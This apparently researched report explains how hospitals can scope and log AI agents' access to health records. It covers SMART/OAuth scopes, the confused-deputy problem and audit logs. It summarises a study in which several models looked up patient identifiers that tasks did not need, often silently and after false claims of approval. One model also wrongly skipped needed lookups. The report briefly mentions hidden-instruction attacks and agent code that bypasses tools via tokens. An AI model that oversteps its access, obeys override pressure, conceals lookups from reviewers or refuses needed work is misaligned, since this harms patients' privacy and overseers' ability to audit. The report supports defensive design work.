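| The tool | The tools return the latest weight and creatinine and create draft orders |
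| The task | Patient 1042, one order, 15 minutes |

The doctor can sign orders, but the assistant can't sign them for her because the hospital hasn't given it that right. The assistant can read test results for any doctor, but it can't show this doctor the results of a patient whose chart she isn't allowed to open.

HL7's *SMART App Launch* specifies how apps get access to FHIR records. An app can request full access on a user's behalf, but it never gets more access than that user has. The specification leaves it to the EHR to determine the user's own rights, so the EHR may refuse a request that the app's permission seems to allow.

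The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (draft, August 2026) extends the idea to organizations where the user has no login. A ticket is a signed statement that an app presents when it asks such an organization for data. The organization grants only the access that all five of these limits allow: the app's request, the ticket, the app's registration, the rules for that type of ticket, and the organization's own policies and technical capabilities. If a system can't enforce one of the ticket's limits, it must reject the request. The draft is not an HL7 standard, and it lets each organization or network decide whether AI agents may use tickets.

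### Whose access the agent uses

An agent can work under a clinician's login, with a patient's *access token*, or under its own service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. An access token is data that a program sends with each request to prove what it may do. A fictitious hospital has 500,000 charts and lets the woman's doctor open 30,000 of them.

| The agent works under | Charts it can reach | Name on the action |
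|---|---|---|
| The doctor's login | 30,000 | The doctor's, and the agent's if the log records it |
| The patient's token | 1 | The patient's, and the agent's if the log records it |
| A service account | Up to 500,000, depending on the hospital's settings | The account's, and the doctor's only if the host passes it on |

An assistant that needs the chart for patient 1042 might swap two digits and request patient 1024 instead. If it is using the doctor's login or a broad service account, the electronic health record (EHR) system may well return the wrong patient's chart. An access token limited to patient 1042 prevents this because the EHR will reject the mistaken request.

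ChatGPT's Epic plugin uses the first arrangement. The second suits an app the woman uses at home to ask about her own results. A service account suits work with no user, such as HL7's example of an alert program that monitors every lab result in a health system. Such a program needs to read many charts but doesn't need to write to any.

A hospital can also combine a clinician's login with the single-patient limit of a patient's token. When a doctor opens an app from a patient's chart, the app can request access to that patient's records only. The doctor's own rights still apply, but a wrong patient number can't open one of the other 29,999 charts. This is the best of the four arrangements for the enoxaparin order.

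If the electronic health record logs only the doctor's name, an investigator can't tell whether she or the AI assistant wrote an order. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the access token identify both the agent and the user. It would also require the audit log to record at least both identities, the tool or data involved, the action, whether the system allowed it, the time and a number that links related requests. The document is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Its authors come from companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, and the draft expires in January 2027 unless they renew it.

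A pharmacist looking at an order doesn't normally see the audit log, so the order itself should also show that an agent wrote it. HL7 is developing a guide for this, AI Transparency on FHIR. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) describes a presentation of the guide by John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security group. The guide uses labels on a record and FHIR's Provenance resource, which documents where a record came from.

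### The confused deputy

A program with wide access may use it for someone who lacks that access. Programmers call this the *confused deputy* problem, after a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Hardy recounts the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, and University of Texas lecture slides with the same title explain the mechanism. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded usage in a billing file. Ordinary users couldn't write to that file, but they could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes. If a user chose the billing file, the system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. It was, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

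The same thing can happen in a hospital without anyone intending harm. A billing clerk who isn't allowed to read psychiatric notes asks an assistant to summarize a patient's stay. The assistant works under a service account that can read every note. The EHR checks that account's permissions and returns the notes, and the clerk reads about a suicide attempt in the summary. The log shows a permitted request from the service account.

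The system's effective access doesn't take the clerk's own permissions into account. The host can fix this by sending the request under the clerk's identity, so that the EHR applies her limits. It could also keep the service account and check the clerk's rights itself, but then the hospital would have to maintain a second copy of the EHR's access rules and update it whenever someone changes jobs.

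An MCP server between the host and the EHR complicates this because it creates two connections, each with its own token. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to the systems behind it, so it needs a separate token for the EHR. Otherwise, the EHR might accept a token that nobody had properly checked, and, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* points out, its logs might show the request as coming from the wrong program.

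The second token can bring the problem back if the MCP server connects to the EHR under a service account, because the request then no longer identifies the doctor or clerk who made it. Kasselman and colleagues describe a way to avoid this called token exchange, in which the server exchanges the token it received for a new one that is valid at the EHR. The hospital should make sure the new token still identifies the user.

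In a chain like this, consent given for one program can also be applied to another. An outside service may store a doctor's approval of an MCP server and skip the consent step for later requests, even if a new request comes from a malicious program that uses the same server. A server that connects many programs under one shared identity must therefore get the user's consent for each program separately.

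Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so these rules apply only where a server checks tokens. A server that runs on the same computer as the host usually takes its credentials from that computer's settings, as Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends. If a programmer at the hospital starts such a server with her own credentials, everyone who uses it may have the same access she does.

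### OAuth tokens and SMART scopes

OAuth is the standard method for giving a program limited access without giving it the user's password, and both SMART and MCP use it. The host sends the doctor to the hospital's authorization server, which issues tokens, and includes a list of the access it is requesting. The doctor logs in and approves the request. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the host exchanges for an access token after proving its identity. The host then attaches the token to each request to the EHR, which checks the token before responding.

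The model doesn't need to see the token, because the host can attach it after the model has written the tool call. Kasselman and colleagues make this a strict requirement. If the token is in the model's conversation, a hidden instruction could get the model to disclose it.

In one common format, the content of the doctor's token would look like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "dosing-assistant",
  "sub": "doctor-17",
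  "aud": "https://ehr.example.org/fhir",
  "scope": "patient/Observation.rs patient/MedicationRequest.c",
  "exp": 1791195300
}
```

The first field identifies the agent and the second identifies the doctor. The third, whose name is short for "audience", identifies the server where the token is valid. The last field is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:15 UTC on 5 October 2026. The authorization server sends the patient number with the token when it issues the token.

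None of these fields gives the purpose. SMART has an optional value called `intent`, but an EHR uses it to choose which of an app's screens to open. The Argonaut Project's tickets come closer. Each has a type, such as a patient's access to her own data or an insurer's review of a claim, and the organization holding the data can choose its policy based on that type.

A *scope* is the part of a token that states which data the token gives access to and which operations it allows. In `patient/Observation.rs`, `patient` limits access to one patient. Other scopes begin with `user`, for everything the user can open, or `system`, for a program that works without a user. `Observation` is the type of FHIR record. The letters at the end give the allowed operations, which can be create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s). An assistant with this scope can therefore read and search the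 patient's measurements but not change them.

A short scope can grant broad access. An asterisk in place of the record type covers every type of record. In an older version of SMART, `write` covered creating, updating and deleting, so an app that still requests it to add orders may also get the right to delete them. HL7's own table of examples lists `patient/*.cruds` for reading all of a patient's data, but that scope also permits changing and deleting the data. The correct scope for reading it is `patient/*.rs`.

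The authorization server may grant less access than the host requested or, less often, more, which SMART also allows for. The host should check the list of granted permissions and refuse to start if it includes access the task doesn't need.

Access tokens should expire soon so that a stolen one is of little use. For longer work, SMART offers refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens. One kind works while the user stays online, and another can keep working after the user logs off. The dosing assistant needs neither for a 15-minute task.

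### One weight, one creatinine and one draft

The narrowest request that SMART's syntax allows for the enoxaparin order might be:

```
launch
patient/Observation.rs?code=http://loinc.org|29463-7
patient/Observation.rs?code=http://loinc.org|2160-0
patient/MedicationRequest.c
```

The first line connects the request to the chart the doctor has open. The second and third limit the assistant to measurements with the codes for body weight and creatinine. The last lets it create medication orders but not read, change or delete them.

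An EHR may not support the second and third lines. SMART lets a program add a filter after a question mark, but HL7 doesn't require EHRs to support any particular filter. Its US Core guide uses broader filters, by category. HL7 advises a program that needs only vital signs to request only that category, and gives a similar scope for laboratory results. With those two categories, the assistant could read the woman's weight and creatinine, but also her blood pressure and any HIV test result.

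The fourth line has a more serious gap, because it permits any new order, including a live one. The syntax seems to offer a solution:

```
patient/MedicationRequest.c?status=draft
```

A hospital can't rely on a scope alone to keep new orders in draft, because one EHR might apply the draft filter to new orders and another might ignore it. The filter looks valid, since programs can search for orders by status, but HL7's examples of filters all concern reading and searching, and SMART does not mention draft status. In a similar case, HL7 lists the scope `patient/Observation.c` for an app that adds blood pressure readings and notes that it is broader than the goal, since the app could add any other measurement too.

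Because the token permits live orders, the software that handles the order has to impose the restriction. An ordering tool that sets the order's status itself applies the restriction to every call that goes through it, but doesn't protect against a bug in the tool or another program that obtains the token.

To make the limit dependable, the EHR has to reject any order from this agent that isn't a draft. Checking the doctor's rights won't block live orders, since she is allowed to place them. The EHR needs a separate rule for the agent, which it can recognize by the identity in the token. If the EHR doesn't support such a rule, the hospital should keep the token inside the ordering tool's server and let no other program use it.

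The same exercise for the other limits shows how much of the permission lies outside the scope:

| Limit | Can a SMART scope set it? | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Only patient 1042 | Yes | The EHR |
| Only weight and creatinine | Only if the EHR supports filters by code | The EHR or a narrow tool |
| Only the latest values | No | A narrow tool |
| New orders, but no changes to old ones | Yes | The EHR |
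| Only drafts | Not reliably | The ordering tool and a rule in the EHR |
| Only one order | No | The ordering tool |
| Only 15 minutes | No, the token's expiry time does | The authorization server and the EHR |

Kasselman and colleagues propose *transaction tokens* for requests that pass between parts of a larger service. These tokens could help enforce the limit of one order, because each is valid only for a particular transaction with particular details. A program can't reuse one for a second order or a higher dose. A hospital would need software that supports them.

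This permission is also too narrow for safe prescribing. The assistant can create an order but can't search for existing ones, so it can't tell whether the woman already has an active order for enoxaparin or takes warfarin. For that it needs `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, which also lets it read her other prescriptions. It probably needs to see her allergies too. The doctor could check all this herself, but then the assistant would save her little more than the arithmetic. A hospital that applies least privilege has to base permissions on everything the assistant needs to do the task safely, which is more than the fields on the order form.

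### Narrow and general tools

The choice of tools can make up for some of what scopes lack. These two calls would both return the woman's creatinine:

```json
[
  { "name": "get_latest_creatinine", "arguments": {} },
  { "name": "search_records",
    "arguments": { "type": "Observation",
                   "query": "patient=1042&code=2160-0" } }
]
```

The first tool takes no arguments. The host supplies the patient from the open chart, and the hospital's programmers wrote the search in advance, including any local code the hospital uses for creatinine. The tool returns one value with its unit and date. The model can't use it to open another chart or another kind of record.

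With the second tool, the model writes the search, so it can get the patient number or the code wrong. If it changes the resource type to DocumentReference, it may retrieve clinical notes. The tool can reach everything its token allows.

General tools exist because clinical questions vary too much for a hospital to write a separate tool for each one in advance. A creatinine tool, for example, won't help if the doctor asks whether the woman has ever bled on an anticoagulant. The FHIR requests in *PhysicianBench* are a compromise between general and narrow tools, with a separate request for each part of the chart. Xu recommends a small set of standard actions and an allowlist of the only tools the agent can call. A hospital could give the dosing assistant three or four narrow tools and keep the general search for an assistant that only answers questions and can't draft orders.

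Limiting what a tool can do doesn't limit what its server's access token permits. If the server that offers `get_latest_creatinine` holds a token for every record in the hospital, a flaw in that server could expose them all. If the agent can run its own code, a program that the model writes might also find the token on the same computer and use it to send requests directly to the EHR, bypassing the tool. The hospital should run such code in an environment without access to tokens, and give each server a token that covers only what its tools do.

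### Rules in the prompt and rules on the server

Writing a rule into the prompt is much easier than changing a tool or an EHR. The hospital can add "Open only the chart of patient 1042 and never place a live order" in a minute. But if the model then requests the chart of patient 1024 and the token permits it, the EHR returns the chart. The rule works only when the model follows it, and a long conversation, an ambiguous request or an instruction hidden in a letter can lead the model to break it.

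A rule on the server doesn't depend on the model. If the access token covers only patient 1042, the EHR refuses requests for any other patient's record, even if somebody has tricked the model or the hospital has replaced it with a new version that responds differently to the prompt. A server rule can also be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way each time, so the hospital's programmers can test it with a few dozen requests before any patient is involved.

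Server rules have to cover every route to the same data. If the EHR blocks a search for psychiatric diagnoses but lets the agent read discharge letters, the agent may find the diagnosis there. A model that gets an error often tries another tool, so this can happen even if the agent isn't trying to get around the rule.

Some instructions can't become server rules. For example, "Read old notes only if the dose depends on something in them" requires a judgment about relevance that the EHR can't make. Rules like this belong in the prompt. The prompt should also explain the limits the server enforces, so the model doesn't waste calls on requests that will fail. But if breaking a rule could injure a patient or disclose a record, the server should enforce it.

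Health Samurai's *An agent-native FHIR server, and why PHRs might finally work* (2026) describes a two-day experiment with a FHIR server that enforces permissions itself. The server limits what each agent can see, removes patients' identities before any data reach the model, validates each change before committing it, and requires a person's approval for clinical writes. The server was only a sketch, so the experiment shows that a programmer can combine these controls, but not how well they would work in a hospital.

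Removing identities would also cause a problem for the dosing assistant. The experiment used Safe Harbor, a HIPAA method that deletes the exact dates of test results and keeps only the year. The assistant then couldn't distinguish this morning's weight from one taken in January. The server would have to check how old the weight was before removing the date.

If the token already permits live orders, a confirmation box on the screen may offer limited protection, because it works only as long as the host waits for the doctor's answer. Kasselman and colleagues therefore state that on-screen confirmation is not enough by itself. The authorization server should request the doctor's approval, for example on her phone, and issue the extra permission only after she agrees. Until then, the EHR would reject a live order even if the host sent one by mistake.

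### What tight limits cost

Specifications describe how limits can make a task fail, but not how often they do. Some of these failures are hard to notice. HL7 warns that a search may succeed even though the EHR has left out results the user isn't allowed to see. A scope limited to the body-weight code 29463-7 can also hide a weight that the hospital filed under a local code, even if the assistant searches more widely.

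The EHR could report that it has withheld something, but for some records the report would itself reveal private information. For example, a clerk who sees that a psychiatric note exists would learn that the patient has seen a psychiatrist. It is safer for the host to add the same sentence to every answer from a restricted search, stating which kinds of record the assistant couldn't search. The doctor then knows not to treat "no history of bleeding" as a finding if the assistant had no access to old notes.

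A refused write is easier to notice because the EHR returns an error, but it can still leave a task half done. An assistant that is allowed to create orders but not update them can't correct a typing error in its own draft, so it has to create a second draft and the doctor has to delete the first. A token that expires after 15 minutes will also stop an assistant that waits 20 minutes for a lab result.

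Permissions are harder to set for agents that choose their own steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at the start, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. A list of appointments and a list of clinics may each be harmless alone, but together they can reveal a diagnosis.

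The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raises these questions in a concept paper but does not answer them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST plans a practical guide, but none of the three uses proposed in the concept paper is specific to healthcare. At first, the project will also exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not cover a case like the OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal.

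One way to limit an agent's access is to start with little and add more when the agent needs it. A draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) advises programs to request only the scopes, or permissions, necessary for what they intend to do, and to request others step by step. A dosing assistant might begin with access to the patient's weight and creatinine, find that the only recorded weight is a year old, and ask to read this week's admission note. The doctor can see what the assistant is requesting and why. But each request interrupts her, and if one order involves ten of them, she will probably stop reading them.

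In an emergency, there may be no time for this. If the woman arrives at the emergency department at night with heavy bleeding, the doctor on duty needs to know which anticoagulant she takes and when she had the last dose, but he may not be on the list of people who can open her chart. HIPAA's security rule requires organizations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. Many EHRs have a *break the glass* function, which lets a clinician open a restricted chart after giving a reason and accepting that someone will review the access later.

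An AI assistant should not be able to "break the glass", or override access limits in an emergency, by itself. If it could, someone might use a hidden instruction about a supposed emergency to make it open any chart in the hospital. The doctor can break the glass in the EHR, and the authorization server can then issue the assistant a token that covers only that patient and expires after perhaps an hour. The later review should cover what both the doctor and the assistant read.

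If the authorization server fails, the assistant can't get a token, but the doctor must still be able to open the chart and order protamine. Hospitals should therefore test that staff can log in to the EHR when the assistant's access is down, especially if both depend on the same login system.

Tight limits also take continual work. A hospital with 50 narrow tools and ten staff roles has 500 combinations to set and review. If a laboratory introduces a new code for creatinine, the creatinine tool can break even though no one has changed the tool. Detailed scopes also make tokens longer. HL7 points out that some web servers accept no more than 8 kilobytes in the part of a request that holds the token. A scope for a single test code takes about 50 characters, so 200 of them would be too long. HL7 suggests putting a short reference in the token and keeping the full list on the server.

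A wildcard such as `patient/*.rs` avoids nearly all of this work, but it covers every type of record that the EHR offers now or adds later. If the hospital starts storing genetic test results in its EHR next year, an assistant it approved for checking doses will be able to read them without anyone deciding that it should.

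## Access that a task does not need

The dosing assistant needs only the woman's weight and creatinine to calculate her enoxaparin dose, but a scope such as `patient/*.rs` also lets it read her address, phone number and insurance details. If it looks those up and then answers "50 mg once daily", her doctor can't tell from the answer that it did. US privacy law may allow such a lookup, but a hospital can set a stricter rule for its agents. One research group has measured how often models would break such a rule.

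### HIPAA's minimum necessary standard

HIPAA's Privacy Rule contains a *minimum necessary* standard. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that a hospital must generally take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the protected health information that the purpose requires. A use takes place inside the organization, while a disclosure passes the data to someone outside it.

The standard doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives information for treatment. It also doesn't apply to giving patients their own information, or to uses and disclosures that a patient has authorized or another law requires. The remaining exceptions concern HIPAA's administrative rules and enforcement by HHS.

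HHS says in an FAQ that uses of PHI for treatment inside a hospital still fall under the standard, so the first exception does not exempt all treatment. The hospital has wide discretion, though, and can grant access by role. Its policy may open entire medical records to the doctors and nurses who treat patients, as long as it says so explicitly and gives a justification. "Case-by-case review of each use is not required," according to HHS.

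| What an agent does | Does the standard apply? | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the woman's chart to help her doctor choose a dose | Yes | Define which roles may see which data, possibly the whole chart |
| Sends her chart to a specialist elsewhere who will treat her | No | – |
| Sends her insurer a routine prior authorization request | Yes | Follow a standard protocol that limits what it sends |
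| Answers an unusual request from the insurer for ten years of her notes | Yes | Review that request individually |
| Shows the woman her own results | No | – |

The standard has the most practical effect on administrative work. If an agent attaches the whole chart to a request for an MRI scan, it sends the insurer far more than the insurer needs. The hospital may rely on the insurer's judgment of what to send if that is reasonable, but it can always decide for itself.

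The standard is much looser for the dosing assistant. If the hospital's policy gives the woman's doctor and the software that helps her access to whole charts, the assistant can probably look up the address without breaking the standard. A hospital that requires every tool call to be necessary for the task is therefore stricter than HIPAA. It has some reason to be, because a doctor who opens a chart may see the address and ignore it, but when an assistant looks it up, the address may go to an outside company.

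HHS wrote this guidance in 2002 and revised it in 2003, long before hospitals had AI agents. Its advisory committee on health data later asked it to update the guidance (NCVHS, 2016). HHS published a new version of the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 that keeps the standard. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, HHS dropped a proposed exception for care coordination and case management after commenters persuaded it that the exception would erode public confidence in the privacy of health information. An insurer's AI agent that helps manage a patient's care will therefore still have to limit the PHI it uses.

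### A test with false identifiers

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tests how often models look up a patient's identity for tasks that don't require it. The paper treats necessity as a rule that an institution may impose on its agents, not as a legal test.

The researchers generated records for 100 synthetic patients and replaced the names, birth dates, phone numbers and other identifiers with *canaries*, false values that a program could later search for. They gave each model three tools. The first returned ten identifiers at once, including the patient's name, address and Social Security number. The other two returned clinical information and lab results, without identifiers or dates. The first tool's description included an instruction to use it only for tasks that explicitly required identifying data.

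Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers: assessing blood sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes drugs, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four needed them because the answer was itself an identifier, such as the patient's record number.

The system prompt set one of four boundary levels:

| Boundary level | What the system prompt contained |
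|---|---|
| Adversarial | An instruction to gather everything with every tool |
| Baseline | No restriction |
| Short instruction | Direct identifiers only when strictly necessary |
| Full policy | An institutional policy based on HIPAA's standard, with the identity tool marked as restricted |

The researchers also framed the user's request in seven ways. One was plain, and the other six pushed the model to open more of the record, for example through claims of authority, urgency or prior approval.

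In the first phase of each trial, the model read the request and chose which tools to call. In the second, it received only the results of those calls and wrote its answer, with no further calls allowed. The researchers could therefore match every lookup to the answer that followed.

One pass through all the combinations took 22,000 trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus went through five passes each, with different wordings of the requests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 went through one each because of the cost. The total was 374,000 trials.

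### Measuring silent access

An access is *silent* if the model calls the identity tool but no identifier appears in its answer. Lee and colleagues measured it with three figures, all for tasks that need no identifiers:

- tool invocation rate = trials with an identity call / all trials
- silent access rate = trials with an identity call but no identifier in the answer / all trials
- audit gap = silent access rate / tool invocation rate

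Suppose a hospital's assistant calculates 200 doses and looks up the patient's identity in 30 of these cases. The tool invocation rate is 30/200, or 15%. The assistant's answer includes the patient's name in 12 of the 30 cases and contains no identifier in the other 18, so the silent access rate is 18/200, or 9%. A reviewer who reads only the answers will miss those 18 lookups, so the audit gap is 18/30, or 60%.

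### How often the models looked

The first three columns of figures in the table cover 10,500 trials per model and exclude the adversarial prompt. The last column covers only the 3,500 trials under the full policy.

| Model | Tool invocation rate | Silent access rate | Audit gap | Silent access under the full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 43% | 2.2% (77 trials) |
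| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 52% | 1.1% (39 trials) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 52% | 6.2% (216 trials) |

Under the full policy, these models called the identity tool much less often, in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. But between 48% and 93% of the remaining calls were silent, so a reviewer reading the answers would still have missed many of them. The pattern was similar with the other wordings of the requests.

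How a request was framed mattered at least as much as the policy. Outside the adversarial prompt, the three models made an unneeded call in 0.3% to 1.3% of plain requests, and in 43% to 76% of requests where the user falsely claimed that the workflow had approval. Under the full policy, every silent access followed a request that tried to override the policy or claimed approval.

The rates in the table are poor estimates of what would happen in a hospital, because six of the seven framings put pressure on the model and most real requests presumably don't. The rates for plain requests are a better guide. At those rates, a hospital with 10,000 plain requests a day would have about 30 to 130 unneeded lookups a day. The result for false approvals also suggests that the host should check the hospital's own systems for an approval, instead of letting the model accept the user's word for it.

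GPT-5.5 did much better. With no restriction in the prompt, it made an unneeded call in 0.51% of trials (about 18 of 3,500), and about 16 of these were silent. It made none under the short instruction or the full policy. It sometimes followed the adversarial prompt, making unneeded calls in 20.9% of those trials.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded calls, even under the adversarial prompt. However, under the short instruction it left out 15.4% of the required calls, about 308 of 2,000. A clerk who asks for a patient's phone number may therefore not get it. A hospital needs to measure both kinds of error, because this model would look perfect if only unneeded calls were counted.

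Claude made no unneeded calls in 14,000 trials, but those trials contained only 140 different combinations of task, framing and boundary level, each repeated for 100 patients. A new kind of request could still produce an unneeded call. The study ran Claude and GPT-5.5 only once, and the reasoning settings differed between models, so it can't establish a reliable ranking.

### Why the models looked, and whether it helped

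Four of the models returned some of the reasoning they wrote before choosing a tool. In 16.8% of the cases in which Claude made no identity call, it wrote that the tool would return PHI and that it would not use the tool. The three models that frequently made unneeded calls often cited the user's instructions or a plan to collect all the information first. In 8.4% to 29.5% of their calls, they acknowledged that the data were PHI and made the call anyway. This range is uncertain because the two models that classified the reasoning agreed on this category only 54% of the time. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its choice.

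Identifiers shouldn't improve an answer about kidney disease, and there was little sign that they did. GPT-5.4 scored the answers on a four-point scale without being told whether the model had looked up the patient's identity. For all three models, answers that followed an identity lookup scored slightly lower on average than the rest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The one exception was DeepSeek when the user falsely claimed approval. Its answers then scored 0.86 points higher if it had made the call, partly because about a quarter of its answers without the call contained only a malformed tool request. With those removed, the gap was still 0.71 points. The scores are rough, since a second model that rescored 300 answers agreed only moderately with the first.

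### What the experiment leaves out

Real charts don't separate identity from clinical data as neatly as the study's tools did. A discharge letter often begins with the patient's name and address, so an agent that needs the letter also sees who the patient is. The study included no free-text notes. Its tools also granted every request, whereas a real EHR would block some of them under its access rules.

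The identity tool also returned more data than some tasks needed. A call made only to get a phone number counted as justified, even though the tool returned the Social Security number with it. Separate tools for contact details and legal identifiers would prevent this, whatever the model does.

The study may have counted some accesses as silent when they were not, because the program searched answers for the exact false values and certain parts of them, and so could miss a paraphrase. The silent access rates are therefore upper bounds. Lee and colleagues also decided which tasks needed identifiers without having clinicians check their decisions. They stress that the rates don't show a breach of the law or harm to a patient.

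### Checking each call before it runs

Prompts alone didn't stop every unneeded call, so the researchers tried a *gate*, a check separate from the model's own choice that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs. They took the identity calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the full policy, 1,356 unneeded and 3,832 needed, and put them through three gates. In the first, DeepSeek judged its own calls in a separate step. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The third was a fixed rule that allowed the identity tool only for certain types of task.

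| Gate | Unneeded calls allowed, of 1,356 | Needed calls refused, of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek checks its own calls | About 12 | About 48 |
| Claude checks DeepSeek's calls | 0 | About 22 |
| Fixed rule by type of task | 0 | 0 |

The two model gates received the user's request, the policy, the tool's description, the proposed call and DeepSeek's reasoning, but not the identifiers. Without a gate, 465 of the 12,500 trials that needed no identifiers (3.72%) ended in silent access. DeepSeek's own check reduced this to two or three trials. All 12 calls it wrongly allowed followed requests to ignore the restrictions. A model that has complied with such a request can apparently do so again when it reviews its own call.

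These are best-case figures. The instructions for both model gates included the rule the researchers had used to label the tasks, so the gates only had to apply that rule, not work out what was necessary. The fixed rule used the labels themselves, so it could not have made a mistake.

A hospital would get requests that no such rule covers. For example, if a doctor asks an assistant to "sort out follow-up" for the woman with the clot, the assistant may need her phone number, or only the date of her next blood test. The experiment can't show how well a gate would handle such cases. It tested the needed calls with only two of the seven framings, and the model couldn't retry a refused call or look for the data elsewhere.

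Even with these error rates, a gate could refuse more needed calls than unneeded ones. Suppose a hospital's agents look up identifiers 10,000 times a month, and only 100 of these lookups are unneeded. DeepSeek's check would stop about 99 of the 100 but would also refuse about 124 of the 9,900 needed ones. Claude's check would stop all 100 and refuse about 57 needed ones. Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on what happens after a refusal. A refusal does little harm if a clerk can find the phone number in the EHR within a minute, but it could do much more if a nurse is trying to reach a patient about a dangerous blood result.

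Lee and colleagues therefore recommend letting people override a refusal if they state a reason, which goes into the log. They warn that without this option, staff may look for ways around the gate. A wrong refusal is more serious when it blocks a clinical order, because it can leave a patient without treatment.

A hospital doesn't need a model as a gate when the host already knows the type of task. The dosing assistant starts from an order form for enoxaparin, so the host can leave the identity tool off the assistant's list. A model gate is useful for assistants that take free-text requests, where someone or something has to infer what the user wants. The gate adds a model call to each request and may send the request, which can contain PHI, to a second company.

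### What the audit log has to record

A hospital can find silent access only by examining the tool calls. An ordinary EHR log may show that the doctor's account opened the chart of patient 1042 at 10:04, which looks perfectly normal because she is treating the patient. To reveal an unneeded lookup, the log has to connect the data that the agent received with the task it was doing. An entry might look like this:

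```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T10:04:12Z",
  "run": "run-5518",
  "user": "doctor-17",
  "agent": "dosing-assistant",
  "patient": "1042",
  "task": "enoxaparin-dose",
  "purpose": "treatment",
  "tool": "get_patient_identity",
  "fields_returned": ["name", "address", "phone"],
  "decision": "allowed"
}
```

The names and numbers are fictitious. You can see the problem from the `task` and `tool` fields, since calculating a dose doesn't require an address. A program can search millions of entries for this combination, and a privacy officer can then review the matches. Without the `task` field, the officer would have to work out from the conversation what the doctor had asked for.

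Lee and colleagues call for logs to include the task and the purpose of use. The host should fill in both whenever it can. If the model fills them in, a user who persuades it to look up an address may also persuade it to record a purpose that justifies the lookup. For free-text requests, the host may have to store the request or a link to it.

The sample entry lists the types of data returned but not the address or phone number themselves. A log that copied the values would create a second store of PHI that the hospital would also have to protect. The run number lets a reviewer find the final answer and check whether it contains an identifier, so a hospital can calculate its own silent access rate.

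The log should also record refused calls. If the dosing assistant tries to open the identity tool 40 times in one day, the gate may have prevented every disclosure, but the hospital still has a faulty prompt or a user testing the access limits.

Computer-use agents are harder to audit for unneeded access, because a log of clicks doesn't show what else was in each screenshot. To know what the model received, the hospital has to keep the screenshots, which are full of PHI, or at least record which parts of each page were visible.

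### The Security Rule on logs

HIPAA's Security Rule, which protects electronic PHI, requires *audit controls*, meaning ways to record and examine activity in the systems that hold it. The rule doesn't specify which data these controls must collect or how often anyone must review the reports, according to a text hosted by the security company Ordr that appears to come from HHS's own explanation of the rule. Each organization has to decide based on its risks and technical capabilities. A log that shows only the doctor's account and the time may therefore satisfy the rule, even though it can't reveal an agent's unneeded lookup.

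On 6 January 2025, HHS proposed a much stricter version in its *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to National Law Review, it would replace the existing standard with one for "audit trail and system log controls" and require organizations to monitor activity in their systems in real time. They would also have to audit their compliance with the Security Rule at least once a year. Real-time monitoring could catch an agent that opens thousands of charts overnight. It would be less useful for catching a single unneeded lookup in a chart that the doctor has a right to open, unless the log also recorded the task.

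HHS may never adopt the proposal in this form. In December 2025, more than 100 hospital systems, provider organizations and industry groups asked HHS to withdraw it, citing the cost and the timetable. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS civil rights office responsible for the rule, said in March 2026 that her office had not decided which changes, if any, to finalize, as TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports.

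The government has since moved the expected date of final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and classified the proposal as a "long-term action", according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The current rule stays in effect until HHS finishes, and each hospital has to decide whether its logs record what an agent was doing when it opened a chart.

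## Human approval and actions taken without it

An audit log can reveal an agent's mistake only after the agent has acted. The usual safeguard for drug orders is to have a person approve them before they take effect. If the dosing assistant drafts an order for 70 mg of enoxaparin twice daily based on the old weight, requiring a doctor's signature protects the patient only if the doctor notices the mistake.

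### From advice to unsupervised action

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) divides medical uses of language models into four levels, according to what the system may do.

| Level | What the system does | Example for the woman with the clot |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explains medical facts without giving advice | Explains what enoxaparin is |
| L1 | Extracts and combines data | Lists her weight, creatinine and current drugs |
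| L2 | Recommends, but takes no action | Recommends 50 mg once daily |
| L3 | Plans and uses tools under supervision | Drafts the order and puts it in her doctor's queue |

Problems left unsolved at one level carry over to the levels above it. If the system extracts an old weight at L1, it will recommend the wrong dose at L2 and draft the wrong order at L3.

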